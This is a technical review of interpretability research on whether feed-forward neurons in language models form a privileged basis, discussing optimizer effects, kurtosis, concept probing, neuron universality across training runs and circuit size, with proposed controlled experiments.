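Adam clearly helps make particular coordinates special in the residual stream, but that conclusion does not automatically apply to feed-forward neurons. The argument that SGD should leave no special axes holds only if rotating the axes leaves the network's function unchanged or the surrounding weights can compensate. In the hidden layer, the elementwise nonlinearity rules out both. An SGD run and a rotated copy of it end in equivalent models only if the axes of the nonlinearity rotate too. SGD can therefore align activations with neurons. In Bird's small autoencoders, activations aligned with neurons under gradient descent with momentum, so alignment does not require Adam.

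Adam could still make the neuron basis more privileged. Suppose one neuron is active on 10% of tokens and another on 0.1%, and that both receive gradients of similar size and direction whenever they are active. The average gradient of the rarer neuron is then 100 times smaller. SGD changes its weights 100 times more slowly, while Adam changes both neurons' weights at about the same rate if the gradients are steady. This might allow rarely active neurons to specialise, which would raise their kurtosis. If Adam worked in rotated coordinates instead, each coordinate would mix many neurons, and the larger gradients of the frequently active ones would determine the step size for all. This is a conjecture, and Adam could also have the opposite effect.

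None of these studies reports how the optimizer affects the kurtosis of neurons relative to random directions. He and colleagues and the OrthoAdam researchers measured the residual stream. Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, replaced AdamW with SGD in a 51-million-parameter model, but tracked the path of the weights during training. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam with Muon for fine-tuning and found that activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher on two, and practically the same on the other two. Those figures are averages over layers, and pretraining had already largely shaped the activations before fine-tuning began.

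The best available hint comes from quantisation tests by Park and colleagues. They stored weights and activations in 4 bits, with and without first rotating the feed-forward layers' hidden activations. A large improvement from rotation indicates that a few neurons had much larger activations than the rest. Before quantisation, all four models in the table had a perplexity between 11.2 and 11.7.

| Training | Residual-stream excess kurtosis | Perplexity at 4 bits | Perplexity at 4 bits with the hidden layer rotated |
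|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | about 100,000 | about 30,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575 | 934 | 15.7 |
| Muon, including embeddings | 361 | about 1,000,000 | 24.5 |
| Full recipe | 0.04 | 19.4 | 13.4 |

The model that used Muon even for its embeddings was useless at 4 bits, but it worked fairly well once the researchers rotated its hidden layers. Its neurons must therefore have had very uneven activations, even though Adam did not train the feed-forward weights. The full recipe removed the outliers from the residual stream, yet rotating the hidden layer still helped. Muon favours no hidden direction, so the nonlinearity is the only obvious operation in these models that acts along the neuron axes.

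This suggests that the neuron basis would remain statistically privileged without Adam, but it gives little evidence of how it would be privileged. The tests measured rounding damage, which can come mostly from a few extreme activations, and a gated nonlinearity produces heavy tails even from Gaussian noise. The tests also cannot establish whether Adam makes the basis more privileged. The Adam model did badly even after the rotation, so large errors must also have arisen outside its hidden layers, and these obscure any effect within them.

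### An experiment to separate the two causes

Separating the causes requires changing the axes of the nonlinearity and the type of optimizer independently. To move the nonlinearity, choose a fixed random rotation Q for each layer and replace φ(z) with

Q⁻¹φ(Qz)

The nonlinearity then acts along the rows of Q, but the computer still stores the weights in the original coordinates, and Adam still normalises their gradients in those coordinates. This applies Bird's construction to a transformer. The layer can still represent exactly the same functions, because multiplying W_in on the left by Q⁻¹ and W_out on the right by Q recovers the ordinary layer. A gated layer must use the same Q for both readings of each neuron.

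Combining the ordinary and rotated nonlinearities with Adam and Muon gives four models:

| | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary nonlinearity | Both causes act along the neuron axes | Only the nonlinearity acts along the neuron axes |
| Rotated nonlinearity | The nonlinearity acts along the rows of Q, and Adam along the stored coordinates | Only the nonlinearity has preferred axes, the rows of Q |

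In each model, the researcher would measure kurtosis along the nonlinearity's axes, the stored coordinates and random directions. The two Muon models provide a check on the method. Because Muon is equivariant to these rotations, kurtosis along the nonlinearity's axes should be the same in both, apart from random variation between runs.

The difference between the ordinary and rotated Adam models along the nonlinearity's axes would measure how much Adam adds by normalising along those same axes. Suppose pre-activations had an excess kurtosis of 2 along these axes in the ordinary Adam model and 1.2 in the rotated Adam and Muon models. The nonlinearity would then account for 1.2, and Adam's sharing of its axes for the other 0.8. If the rotated Adam model also had heavier tails along its stored coordinates than along random directions, Adam would be able to privilege hidden axes on its own. If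 the rotated Adam model differed from the Muon models along the nonlinearity's axes, Adam would be affecting alignment even without sharing those axes.

Post-activations would have heavy tails along the nonlinearity's axes in all four models, because rectifying even pure noise produces them. The main comparison should therefore use pre-activations and the matched Gaussian baseline. The researcher should also compare the models at equal loss, over several random seeds. Residual-stream outliers would also affect the pre-activations, and they would be much larger with Adam. Giving every read from and write to the residual stream its own random rotation, as Elhage and colleagues did, would nearly eliminate these outliers without hurting performance.

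The experiment would take little compute at small scale. The 12-million-parameter model trained with Adam in under 15 minutes on a single H100 GPU, and Muon avoids the long training runs that SGD needs. It would be worth repeating at a few larger sizes, because the residual-stream outliers in the GPT-2-style models grew with model size, with average kurtosis rising from 78 at 60 million parameters to 352 at 1.4 billion.

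## Do single neurons carry more meaning than random directions?

Kurtosis doesn't depend on which tokens activate a neuron, so heavy tails are at best weak evidence that the neuron is meaningful. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) measured how well short written descriptions predicted the activations of directions learned from the residual stream of small language models. The scores correlated only weakly with kurtosis, at 0.24 in one part of the paper and 0.15 in another. Even a correlation of 0.24 would account for only about 6% of the variation in scores.

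Testing whether single neurons carry more meaning than random directions requires a direct measure of what they represent. Researchers have either picked a known property and searched for a direction that tracks it, or picked a direction and tried to describe what activates it.

### Searching for known concepts

In an MIT master's thesis, *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, Kearney (2023) took the first approach with GPT-2 medium. Kearney labelled the tokens of ordinary English sentences for 12 concepts, such as whether a token is a plural noun or repeats an earlier token. For each concept, Kearney sampled 5,000 tokens that fit it and 5,000 that didn't, matching the two groups by token and position where possible.

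The thesis compares six sets of directions. The first two are the neurons' input weights (the rows of W_in) and output weights (the columns of W_out). The next two are the singular vectors of these matrices, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly the matrix reads or writes along them. The last two are the coordinate axes of the residual stream and the singular vectors of the residual-stream vectors.

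For every direction, Kearney took its dot product with each token's residual-stream vector, used half of the tokens to choose a threshold that separated the two groups, and measured accuracy on the other half. Guessing gives 0.5. Each set's score is the accuracy of its single best direction. At layer 6, after attention has added its output and just before the feed-forward layer reads the stream, five of the concepts gave these scores:

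| Directions | Number | Repeated token | Plural noun | Past-tense verb | Adverb | In a noun phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron input weights | 4,096 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Neuron output weights | 4,096 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Singular vectors of input weights | 1,024 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Singular vectors of output weights | 1,024 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
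| Residual-stream axes | 1,024 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Singular vectors of the residual stream | 1,024 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The result for repeated tokens is more impressive than the one for plural nouns. Before the first layer, no set scored above 0.51 on repeated tokens, because a token's initial vector contains no information about earlier text. The input weights already scored 0.91 on plural nouns, because "cats" and "cat" are different tokens and the groups could not be matched.

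The dot products with the input weights are essentially pre-activations, so the advantage of this set cannot be a by-product of rectification.

The advantage is not universal. It had almost disappeared for repeated tokens by layer 11, where all six sets scored between 0.59 and 0.63. No set scored above 0.66 in any reported layer at detecting the third-to-last token of a sentence. After the first feed-forward layer had added its output to the stream, output weights detected repeated tokens better than input weights did, scoring 0.92 against 0.77, which makes sense because a layer writes along its output weights.

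### The missing control

Kearney concluded that the results support the theoretical case for a privileged basis. But the two neuron sets each contain 4,096 candidate directions, while the other sets each contain 1,024, and the best of 4,096 will tend to beat the best of 1,024 even if all of them are random. The set of output weights, which is as large as the winning set, came second for most concepts. The comparison therefore needs a seventh set of 4,096 random directions.

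A rough calculation suggests that set size explains little of the gap. Suppose a concept shifts the residual-stream vectors by a fixed amount, and all other variation is Gaussian and equal in every direction. A random direction then detects the concept better the more it overlaps with the shift. The largest overlap is typically 3.40 standard deviations among 1,024 random directions and 3.76 among 4,096, about 11% greater. If the best of 1,024 directions had an accuracy of 0.63, the best of 4,096 would reach only about 0.64, far below 0.89.

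Luck in selecting the best direction also has little effect on the result. The description of the method suggests that Kearney selected it by its accuracy on the test tokens. If so, the best of 4,096 uninformative directions would score about 0.525 by chance.

Real residual streams do not vary equally in every direction, so the calculation cannot replace the experiment. As with the kurtosis of pre-activations, the experiment should include both directions drawn from the whole residual stream and random mixtures of the trained input weights. Directions from the whole stream would also serve as an untrained baseline, because an untrained layer's input weights are random directions.

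Comparing neurons with the singular vectors of the input weights gives some evidence that individual neurons matter. Rotating the hidden layer by a matrix Q replaces W_in with QW_in, which has the same singular vectors in the residual stream. These vectors therefore describe what the layer as a whole reads and contain no information about individual neurons. They scored 0.64 on repeated tokens, against 0.89 for the neurons.

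Many neurons write along the direction they read or its opposite, so the output weights are not a neutral comparison. Kearney found this pattern in GPT-2 medium and suggested that it partly explains why the output weights did so well.

### Describing what a neuron responds to

Kearney's method identifies one good neuron per concept and leaves thousands of others unexamined. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that can score any neuron. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate the neuron and writes a short description of what they have in common. A language model then uses only this description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

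Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that the neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL had an average score of 0.147. Bills and colleagues started from random directions in that layer and adjusted them to raise their scores, reaching an average of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of neurons. Because the search maximised the same score used to judge it, this is a generous estimate of how high other directions can score. Still, the result shows that some directions in the layer are much easier to describe than a typical neuron.

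The 2023 post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* applied the method to neurons, random directions and a learned dictionary in a feed-forward layer of Pythia-70M. The learned directions scored higher than both neurons and random directions. Only about the first 30 of the 2,048 principal components did better than neurons. The directions found by ICA, which searches for non-Gaussian activations, did no better than neurons. The post concluded that features are "only weakly anchored to the neuron basis".

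Each learned direction in that dictionary also had a threshold that silenced weak activations, which might have made the direction easier to describe. But the learned directions kept their advantage when the researchers removed the thresholds, and random directions did not score noticeably better when given similar ones.

Cunningham and colleagues also found many directions in feed-forward layers that were easier to describe than neurons, but their dictionaries worked less well there than in the residual stream. In a dictionary with twice as many directions as neurons, fewer than half of the directions might be active enough to score. The comparison therefore covers only directions that remained active after training, whereas the neurons were not selected this way.

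### How the scoring can mislead

The usual version of the score combines passages that strongly activate a direction with passages chosen at random. Suppose a direction's activation is near 10 throughout five passages and near 0 throughout five others, fluctuating by about 1 from token to token. Given a description such as "lists of numbers", the model might predict 10 for every token in the first group and 0 for every token in the second. The correlation between predicted and actual activations would be 0.98, although the description explains none of the variation within any passage.

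The 2023 post reports this problem in the residual stream, whose axes at first scored well above random directions. Several axes had high activations throughout passages of mostly numbers. The learned directions did not outperform the axes in the combined score, but they did in both groups when the researchers scored the strongly activating and random passages separately. Cunningham and colleagues set negative activations to zero before scoring and found the residual-stream axes no easier to describe than random directions.

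Random directions in a feed-forward layer also have a disadvantage that has little to do with training, because each one mixes thousands of post-activations. If a direction sums k independent signals of equal strength, a description that perfectly captures one of them has a correlation of only 1/√k with the sum, which is 0.1 for 100 signals. The neurons of an untrained layer might therefore also score higher than random mixtures of them, for instance because each neuron responds to a few tokens whose vectors happen to align with its input weights.

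Heap and colleagues found that descriptions of autoencoder directions often scored about as well in randomly initialized transformers as in trained ones. A gap between neurons and random directions would therefore support the claim that neurons carry more meaning only if it were larger in a trained model than in an untrained one.

### When random directions look equally meaningful

Some researchers have found no difference. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, studied networks that classify handwritten digits and photographs. They collected the images that most strongly activated single units in a late layer, then did the same for random directions in that layer. In both cases the images seemed to share something recognisable, such as a rounded stroke in a certain place. They concluded that the space as a whole carries the meaning, rather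 than individual units.

These were hidden units, so the finding directly challenges the semantic claim, at least for image models. But the researchers judged the images by eye and reported no score.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues studied the same question with labelled images in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). They marked the image locations where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these with the pixels that showed each of 1,197 concepts. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the two regions overlapped by more than 4% of their combined area. Random rotations reduced the number of concepts with a detector, although the rotated layer was just as useful for classification.

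The two methods can disagree because they measure different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked for any property that a few top images shared, and could name it after seeing them. Zhou and colleagues fixed the concepts in advance and penalised a unit both for missing a concept and for responding to something else. A direction whose top ten images all show dogs, but which usually doesn't respond to dogs and often responds to cars, would pass the first test and fail the second.

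In language models, the best-known negative result comes from Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a transformer that produces a vector of 768 numbers to represent a sentence. For single coordinates and for random directions, the researchers collected the ten sentences with the highest values and looked for patterns. They also inspected random sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Two people judged each set, with these results:

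| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Single coordinates | 25 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The study is weak evidence about feed-forward neurons. The coordinates it calls neurons belong to the final residual-stream vector, not to the hidden layer of a feed-forward block. No elementwise nonlinearity acts directly on them, so there was little architectural reason to expect them to carry more meaning than random directions. The samples were also small, so the results are compatible with a real difference of up to about 20 percentage points in either direction.

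Studies of neurons still need its comparison with random directions. Someone who had inspected only the coordinates would have concluded that 80% of them were meaningful, without knowing that random directions did equally well.

The patterns also changed with the collection of text. On questions from Quora, one coordinate seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia sentences, the same coordinate seemed to respond to historical events or to sentences that begin with a date. Across four collections of text, each coordinate showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

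Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this largely to the geometry of BERT's vector space. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences farthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together, and so to resemble one another, even if the direction has no meaning of its own.

This weakens all evidence from top examples unless random directions go through the same procedure. That evidence includes the SoLU ratings and later tests in which a judge sorts a neuron's strongest activations. Top examples also cover little of what a neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small share of its causal effect, and that its weaker activations often come from very different inputs.

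### Splitting neurons into parts

If a neuron responds to several things, it may be possible to separate them while keeping the neuron as the unit of analysis. Avrahamy and colleagues use a method called ROTATE to recover several concepts from one neuron's weights in rounds. After each rotation, ROTATE records the result as one component, masks the vocabulary tokens that this component favours most strongly and searches again. The researchers ran 50 rounds for each weight vector.

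One study tested the components of 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. For texts that strongly activated a neuron, a language model was given descriptions of five components and chose the one that best explained the activation. One was the neuron's component that best matched the text, and the other four came from other neurons. The model chose correctly 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 49% for components from sparse autoencoders and 20% for guessing.

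Removing a component from the neuron's gate weights also drove the neuron's activation towards zero on the texts matched to that component, but hardly changed it on other texts. Part of this effect is expected, because the researchers matched each text to the component that overlapped most with its residual-stream vector, so removing that component takes away a large part of the activation.

ROTATE maximises the kurtosis of a weight vector's scores for the vocabulary tokens, not of a neuron's activations, so the calculation involves no text. Changing a neuron's output weights, v_i, can change this kurtosis by changing which tokens the neuron promotes, but it doesn't change how strongly the neuron activates on a given input. For example, a neuron could strongly promote the names of the months and still have Gaussian activations.

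ROTATE also does not rotate the hidden layer. It changes one neuron's weight vector within the residual stream and never mixes neurons.

These results are good evidence that many neurons combine several coherent meanings. They do not show that neurons are special in this respect, because the paper's random baseline is chance performance, not a set of random directions. Applying ROTATE to random mixtures of neuron weights would show whether those split into equally coherent parts. Training does appear to have an effect, since the vocabulary kurtosis of the neurons' weights in OLMo 2 7B rose sharply early in training.

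### What "better than random, worse than learned" implies

The evidence suggests that neurons carry more meaning than random directions but less than learned ones. A learned dictionary should do at least as well as the neurons if its training succeeds, because it can use any direction, including the neuron axes. Kearney's results make the semantic claim, that neurons carry more meaning than random directions, likely for GPT-2 medium, although nobody appears to have run the control with random directions.

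Even if the whole ordering is correct, we can infer little from it about how closely features align with neurons. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons and a feature's direction has equal weight on k of them. Its overlap with the best-matching neuron is 1/√k. The best of 4,096 random directions typically has an overlap of about 0.06, and a perfectly learned direction has an overlap of 1.

| Neurons the feature is spread over | Best neuron | Best random direction |
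|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The best neuron falls between the random and learned directions whenever the feature is spread over more than one but fewer than about 300 neurons. This ordering therefore rules out only the extremes, in which every feature has its own neuron or features are entirely unrelated to the neuron axes. To narrow the range, researchers would have to measure how far the best neuron is from the random directions and from the learned directions in the same layer, using equal numbers of neurons and of each kind of direction.

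The average can also hide large differences between neurons. Kearney's scores of around 0.9 are compatible with the average description score of 0.147, because Kearney reported the best of 4,096 neurons for each concept, while Bills and colleagues averaged over neurons. Both results would follow if a few hundred neurons in a layer each tracked one recognisable property and the rest were hardly better than random mixtures. The basis would then be semantically privileged mainly because of a minority of its neurons, and a neuron picked at random would usually be hard to interpret.

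## Do separately trained models arrive at the same neurons?

If a minority of neurons track recognisable properties, a second training run might produce the same neurons. One can check by running both models on the same text and seeing whether a neuron in one is active on the same tokens as some neuron in the other.

### The matching test

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) paired the neurons of separately trained image networks in this way. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) later described two hypotheses that such a comparison can distinguish. The "arbitrary basis" hypothesis is that two networks learn similar activation spaces, but each training run orients the neuron axes within that space at random. The "convergent basis" hypothesis is that the axes also recur across training runs.

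Randomly rotating one model's axes tests whether they align with the other model's axes more than chance would predict. If the two sets of axes were already related by a random rotation, another random rotation would, on average, leave the neurons matching as well as before. If the matches get worse, the original axes were at least partly aligned.

For two models A and B, the test has four steps:

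1. Run both models on the same text and record every neuron's activation at every token.
2. For each neuron in A, compute its correlation with every neuron in B and keep the highest value.
3. Rotate the activations in each layer of B at random, and find the highest correlation between the same neuron in A and any rotated axis.
4. Subtract the rotated value from the original one. If the axes are arbitrary, the difference should average about zero.

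The rotated baseline is essential because the highest of thousands of correlations is well above zero even by chance, and wider layers offer more candidates. Khosla and Williams illustrate the problem with two three-neuron networks that have nothing in common and a six-neuron network that matches both. Best-match scoring gives each small network a perfect score of 1 against the large one. Their own measure, which must use all the neurons of both networks equally, gives 0.5. The rotated baseline instead accounts for width by having as many candidate axes as there were neurons.

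### Neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues ran this test on five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random seeds. They correlated each of the 98,304 neurons in one model with every neuron in the other four, across 100 million tokens. For the baseline, they multiplied each layer's post-activations by a random Gaussian matrix, whose rows point in random, nearly perpendicular directions. A neuron's "excess correlation" is the difference from the fourth step, averaged over the other four models.

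Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. Only 1,253 neurons, about 1.3%, met this threshold. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. They suggest that larger models may have proportionally fewer universal neurons, but size cannot be the whole explanation because Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small.

A neuron that matched well in one model usually matched about as well in the others. On average, its best correlation in the most similar model was only 0.05 higher than in the least similar one. Its best matches tended to be at a similar depth.

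The universal neurons had skewed, heavy-tailed pre-activations and large negative biases, and they were active on fewer tokens than other neurons in their layer. They also had larger weights, which suggests that they are useful, since training penalised large weights. Some of the association between universality and rare activity may come from the measure itself. A frequently active neuron probably shares more of its variation with the rest of its layer, so random mixtures match it better and its excess correlation is lower.

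Many universal neurons have a recognisable role. The most common kind responds to a particular word or word fragment and is found mostly in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responds to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to a comma in the previous token, to a position in the text, to plurals, or to places in Canada or Japan. In later layers, nearly all universal neurons raise or lower the probability of a group of tokens, such as years. Both the convergent and semantic claims seem to hold for these neurons. But the researchers concentrated on neurons that matched across models, so it is unclear how much less interpretable the others are.

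Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training, using 5 million tokens. They counted matches with one other model at a time instead of averaging over four, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the 4.2% above. The share of universal neurons depended heavily on the threshold:

| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
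|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most of the matches had therefore formed by a quarter of the way through training. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were.

Nandan and colleagues also set the universal neurons' activations to zero, which changed the models' predictions substantially, most of all in the first layer. They report that removing all the other neurons had little effect. This is hard to believe if the control included all of them, because they make up about 94% of the feed-forward neurons. The result would be easier to interpret if the two groups were the same size and came from the same layers.

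### Residual-stream axes in 12 models

Matching models from different families is harder because they split text into tokens differently. De Varda and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging each model's activations over whole sentences. Their study covers 12 models from six families, but it examines residual stream coordinates, not feed-forward neurons.

They ran the models on 627 sentences and compared Pythia-160M with each of the 11 others and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed. For every coordinate in one model, they used 60% of the sentences to find the coordinate in the other model with the strongest positive or negative correlation. They then measured each pair's correlation on a separate 20%, so a pair that matched by luck would score poorly. They used the remaining 20% to choose the rotation that gave the best match.

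The correlation fell from 0.27 along the original axes to 0.25 after a random rotation. This drop was small but consistent (0.021, 95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), and the correlation fell steadily with further rotation. The two Pythia-160M models matched best of any pair, at 0.30, but a random rotation lowered their correlation by about as much as it did for the other pairs. Sharing an architecture and training data therefore improved the match without giving the original axes a larger advantage over rotated ones.

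Both averages were far below the correlation for the best rotation, so de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical". They found the same ordering when they matched coordinates to linguistic properties or to brain scans of people reading the sentences. In the two brain experiments, a random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 and from 0.071 to 0.052. For the linguistic properties, a single rotation fitted to all 16 tests did about as well as a separate rotation for each, so the original axes do not fall short merely because the best axes differ between tests.

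The original axes gained most of their advantage during training. Between pairs of Pythia models that differed only in seed and data order, the advantage averaged 0.003 before training, which is consistent with zero, and 0.014 at the end. The Adam optimizer is one possible cause.

These figures do not estimate the effect in feed-forward layers. De Varda and colleagues take the neuron basis to be privileged by construction, in the architectural sense, and did not test whether neurons converge. They suggest that if a few neurons supply most of what a feed-forward layer writes to one residual-stream coordinate, that coordinate may take on their pattern of responses. The coordinate would then recur across models if those neurons did. They leave this for future work.

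### Stronger convergence in vision

In image classifiers, Khosla and Williams found that units matched best along the original axes, and that the match worsened steadily as they rotated one network. This held in early and late layers, and for networks with different seeds, architectures and training images. De Varda and colleagues report that the original axes come much closer to the best rotation in vision networks than in language models. They speculate that language requires the same vector to represent more kinds of information at once, which would favour mixing features across axes.

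Brown and colleagues found that trained image networks match each other imperfectly, and usually worse than untrained ones do. This is compatible with the vision results because the studies use different baselines. Two trained networks can match better than they would after a rotation but still worse than two untrained networks, which may have more in common because they do little more than mix the same pixels at random.

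Brown and colleagues also copied the first two blocks of one trained network into another, froze them and trained the rest from a new random start. The neurons in the two networks then matched much better. Differences in the early blocks therefore seem to affect the later ones, which could make later neurons differ between networks even if each network depends on its own axes.

In vision models, factors other than the nonlinearity may also create special axes. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) predicted brain scans from small subsets of a network's coordinates. In some image transformers, the original coordinates gave better predictions than randomly rotated ones, even though no nonlinearity acts on the layer outputs the study used. With the same architecture, this advantage was larger after training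 on images paired with text, or on unlabeled images, than after training to classify images.

### A reason for neurons to agree

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that under certain conditions two networks must share their neuron axes. Suppose, at each of two consecutive layers, a linear map (plus a constant) turns one ReLU network's pre-activations into the other's. Each neuron creates a crease in the next layer's pre-activations wherever its own pre-activation crosses zero. A linear map that loses no information cannot move or remove a crease, so both networks must have creases in the same places. Each neuron in one network must then have a partner in the other whose pre-activation is a multiple of its own.

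The theorem covers only neurons whose pre-activations cross zero on the data and whose output the next layer uses. Yamins and Nayebi prove a similar result for softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, and extend the argument to transformers, where it applies to feed-forward neurons but not to residual-stream coordinates. It therefore cannot explain the results of de Varda and colleagues.

They also argue that networks which solve a sufficiently hard task in the same way at the output must agree in earlier layers too, provided that they have no redundant neurons. They expect large language models to use a substantial share of their neurons, which would imply many matches. The 1.3% in GPT-2 medium suggests that at least one of the conditions fails badly there. For example, the models' layers may be only roughly related by linear maps. The theory allows for such errors, but its bound includes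 constants that nobody has calculated, so it does not yet predict how many neurons should match in a real model.

Measuring how well one model's pre-activations linearly predict another's would help test whether the theory explains convergence in language models. If it does, neurons should match more often in layers where this prediction is more accurate.

### Matches without shared abstractions

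The GPT-2 models share their training data, vocabulary and way of encoding position. A neuron that responds to one word could recur because every model receives that word as a separate token, and neurons of this kind are the most common among the universal ones. Such matches support the convergent claim, since rotated axes do not reproduce them, but they are weak evidence that the models have formed the same abstractions.

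Rectification could also give the original axes a small advantage. If two layers read the same Gaussian input with zero biases, and the input directions of two neurons, one from each layer, overlap by 0.5, the neurons' outputs have a correlation of 0.43 after ReLU. A random mixture of many second-layer neurons, with the same overlap in its overall direction, has a correlation of only 0.37 with the first-layer neuron, because mixing makes the rectified shape less distinct. Two layers whose neurons were placed independently could therefore pass the test by a narrow margin.

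This cannot explain the universal neurons. If the input varied equally along 768 dimensions, the largest chance overlap between a given neuron and the 36,864 neurons of another GPT-2 small model would be about 0.15, and the advantage would be only about 0.005. But the same effect could contribute to a small average difference. Running the test on untrained models and on pre-activations would show how much of the advantage comes from training.

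### Mismatches between meaningful axes

Gurnee and colleagues take the low share of universal neurons as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of a network's behaviour. They may be right, but this does not show that the axes of the other 98.7% of neurons are arbitrary.

Take the hypothetical neuron that responds to recipes and chess notation, each of which makes up 1% of tokens. Suppose a second training run pairs recipes with baseball scores instead, which are equally common. Each neuron is then on for 2% of tokens, and they are on together for 1%, so their correlation is

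(0.01 − 0.02²) / (0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 0.49

Neither neuron could count as universal at a threshold of 0.5, even before subtracting the baseline. Yet both axes have a kurtosis of 48 and carry far more information about recipes than a random direction. The two runs learned the same features but combined them differently. A similar mismatch would arise if one model used a single neuron for a feature and another split it between two.

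The image networks of Brown and colleagues support this distinction, since each depended on its own axes, which the others did not share. Many sets of axes may therefore work well, even though a randomly chosen set does not.

A count of universal neurons can also miss weak convergence across a whole layer. If every neuron had an excess correlation of 0.1, none would pass the threshold, but the neuron basis would still be slightly convergent. Comparing the average excess over all neurons with the same average for untrained models would better measure how far the claim holds.

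## Are a model's circuits simpler when written in neurons?

A neuron with no counterpart in other models can still be a good unit for describing how its own model works. Researchers often describe this using circuits, which are small parts of a model's computation that account for its behaviour on some task. A circuit's nodes are units such as neurons or dictionary features, counted separately at each token, and its edges show how strongly one node influences another. If the neuron axes are privileged, circuits made of neurons should need fewer nodes than circuits made of arbitrary directions.

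### How the basis changes a circuit's size

To test a circuit, researchers replace the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average over many texts. This is called ablation, and it removes whatever the unit knew about the particular input. Suppose the task is to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and not "has". The score is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two verbs. A circuit's faithfulness is

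(score with only the circuit intact − score with everything ablated) / (score of the full model − score with everything ablated)

Completeness uses the same formula, but with only the circuit ablated, so a good circuit has faithfulness near 1 and completeness near 0. For example, if the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0, the circuit alone 3.6, and the model without the circuit 0.2, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.05.

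The number of nodes needed to recover an effect depends heavily on the axes. Suppose one neuron in a layer of 10,000 carries the difference between singular and plural. A random rotation spreads that neuron's axis over all 10,000 new coordinates. If its weights on those coordinates are q_1, …, q_n, coordinate i carries a share q_i² of the effect. The weights are approximately Gaussian, and the largest 32% of Gaussian draws by magnitude hold 80% of the total squared length, so recovering 80% of the effect takes about 3,200 rotated coordinates instead of one neuron. If 100 neurons shared the effect evenly, the rotated basis would still need about 3,200, because a random rotation spreads every direction in the same way.

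### Subject-verb agreement in about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues traced agreement circuits in Llama 3.1 8B with a standard benchmark of four sentence templates. For each template, they found a circuit using 300 pairs of inputs, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and tested it on 40 other pairs.

They ranked units by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributes to the score. The simplest estimate multiplies the change in a unit's activation between the two sentences by the gradient, the slope of the score with respect to that activation. This is inaccurate when the slope varies between the two activation values. Integrated Gradients, a common remedy, averages the slope over several intermediate activations, but it is noisy in deep models.

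Arora and colleagues obtained better results with RelP, which computes one gradient through a simplified copy of the model. The copy fixes parts of each nonlinear step at the values they take on the input in question. For example, Swish(g) equals g times a factor between 0 and 1. With that factor fixed at s, a gated neuron's activation, Swish(g)·u, becomes s·g·u. Both g and u grow in proportion to the layer's input, so multiplying the input by the gradient counts the activation twice, and RelP halves the gradient to correct this. Arora and colleagues use the simplified copy only to rank the units, then test the circuits on the original model.

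With Integrated Gradients, circuits made of post-activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the feed-forward layers' output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. RelP eliminated the remaining difference in size. In a model with roughly 459,000 neurons at each token, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons were also competitive with autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models.

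The comparison did not include a random rotation of the hidden layer, the kind of control that de Varda and colleagues applied to residual-stream axes. The layer outputs come closest, because each output coordinate mixes all 14,336 neurons of a layer. But W_out compresses 14,336 numbers into 4,096, so it is not a rotation, and contributions from different neurons can cancel. The output coordinates with the highest attributions were also concentrated in the last two layers, while the neurons were spread over the model's depth.

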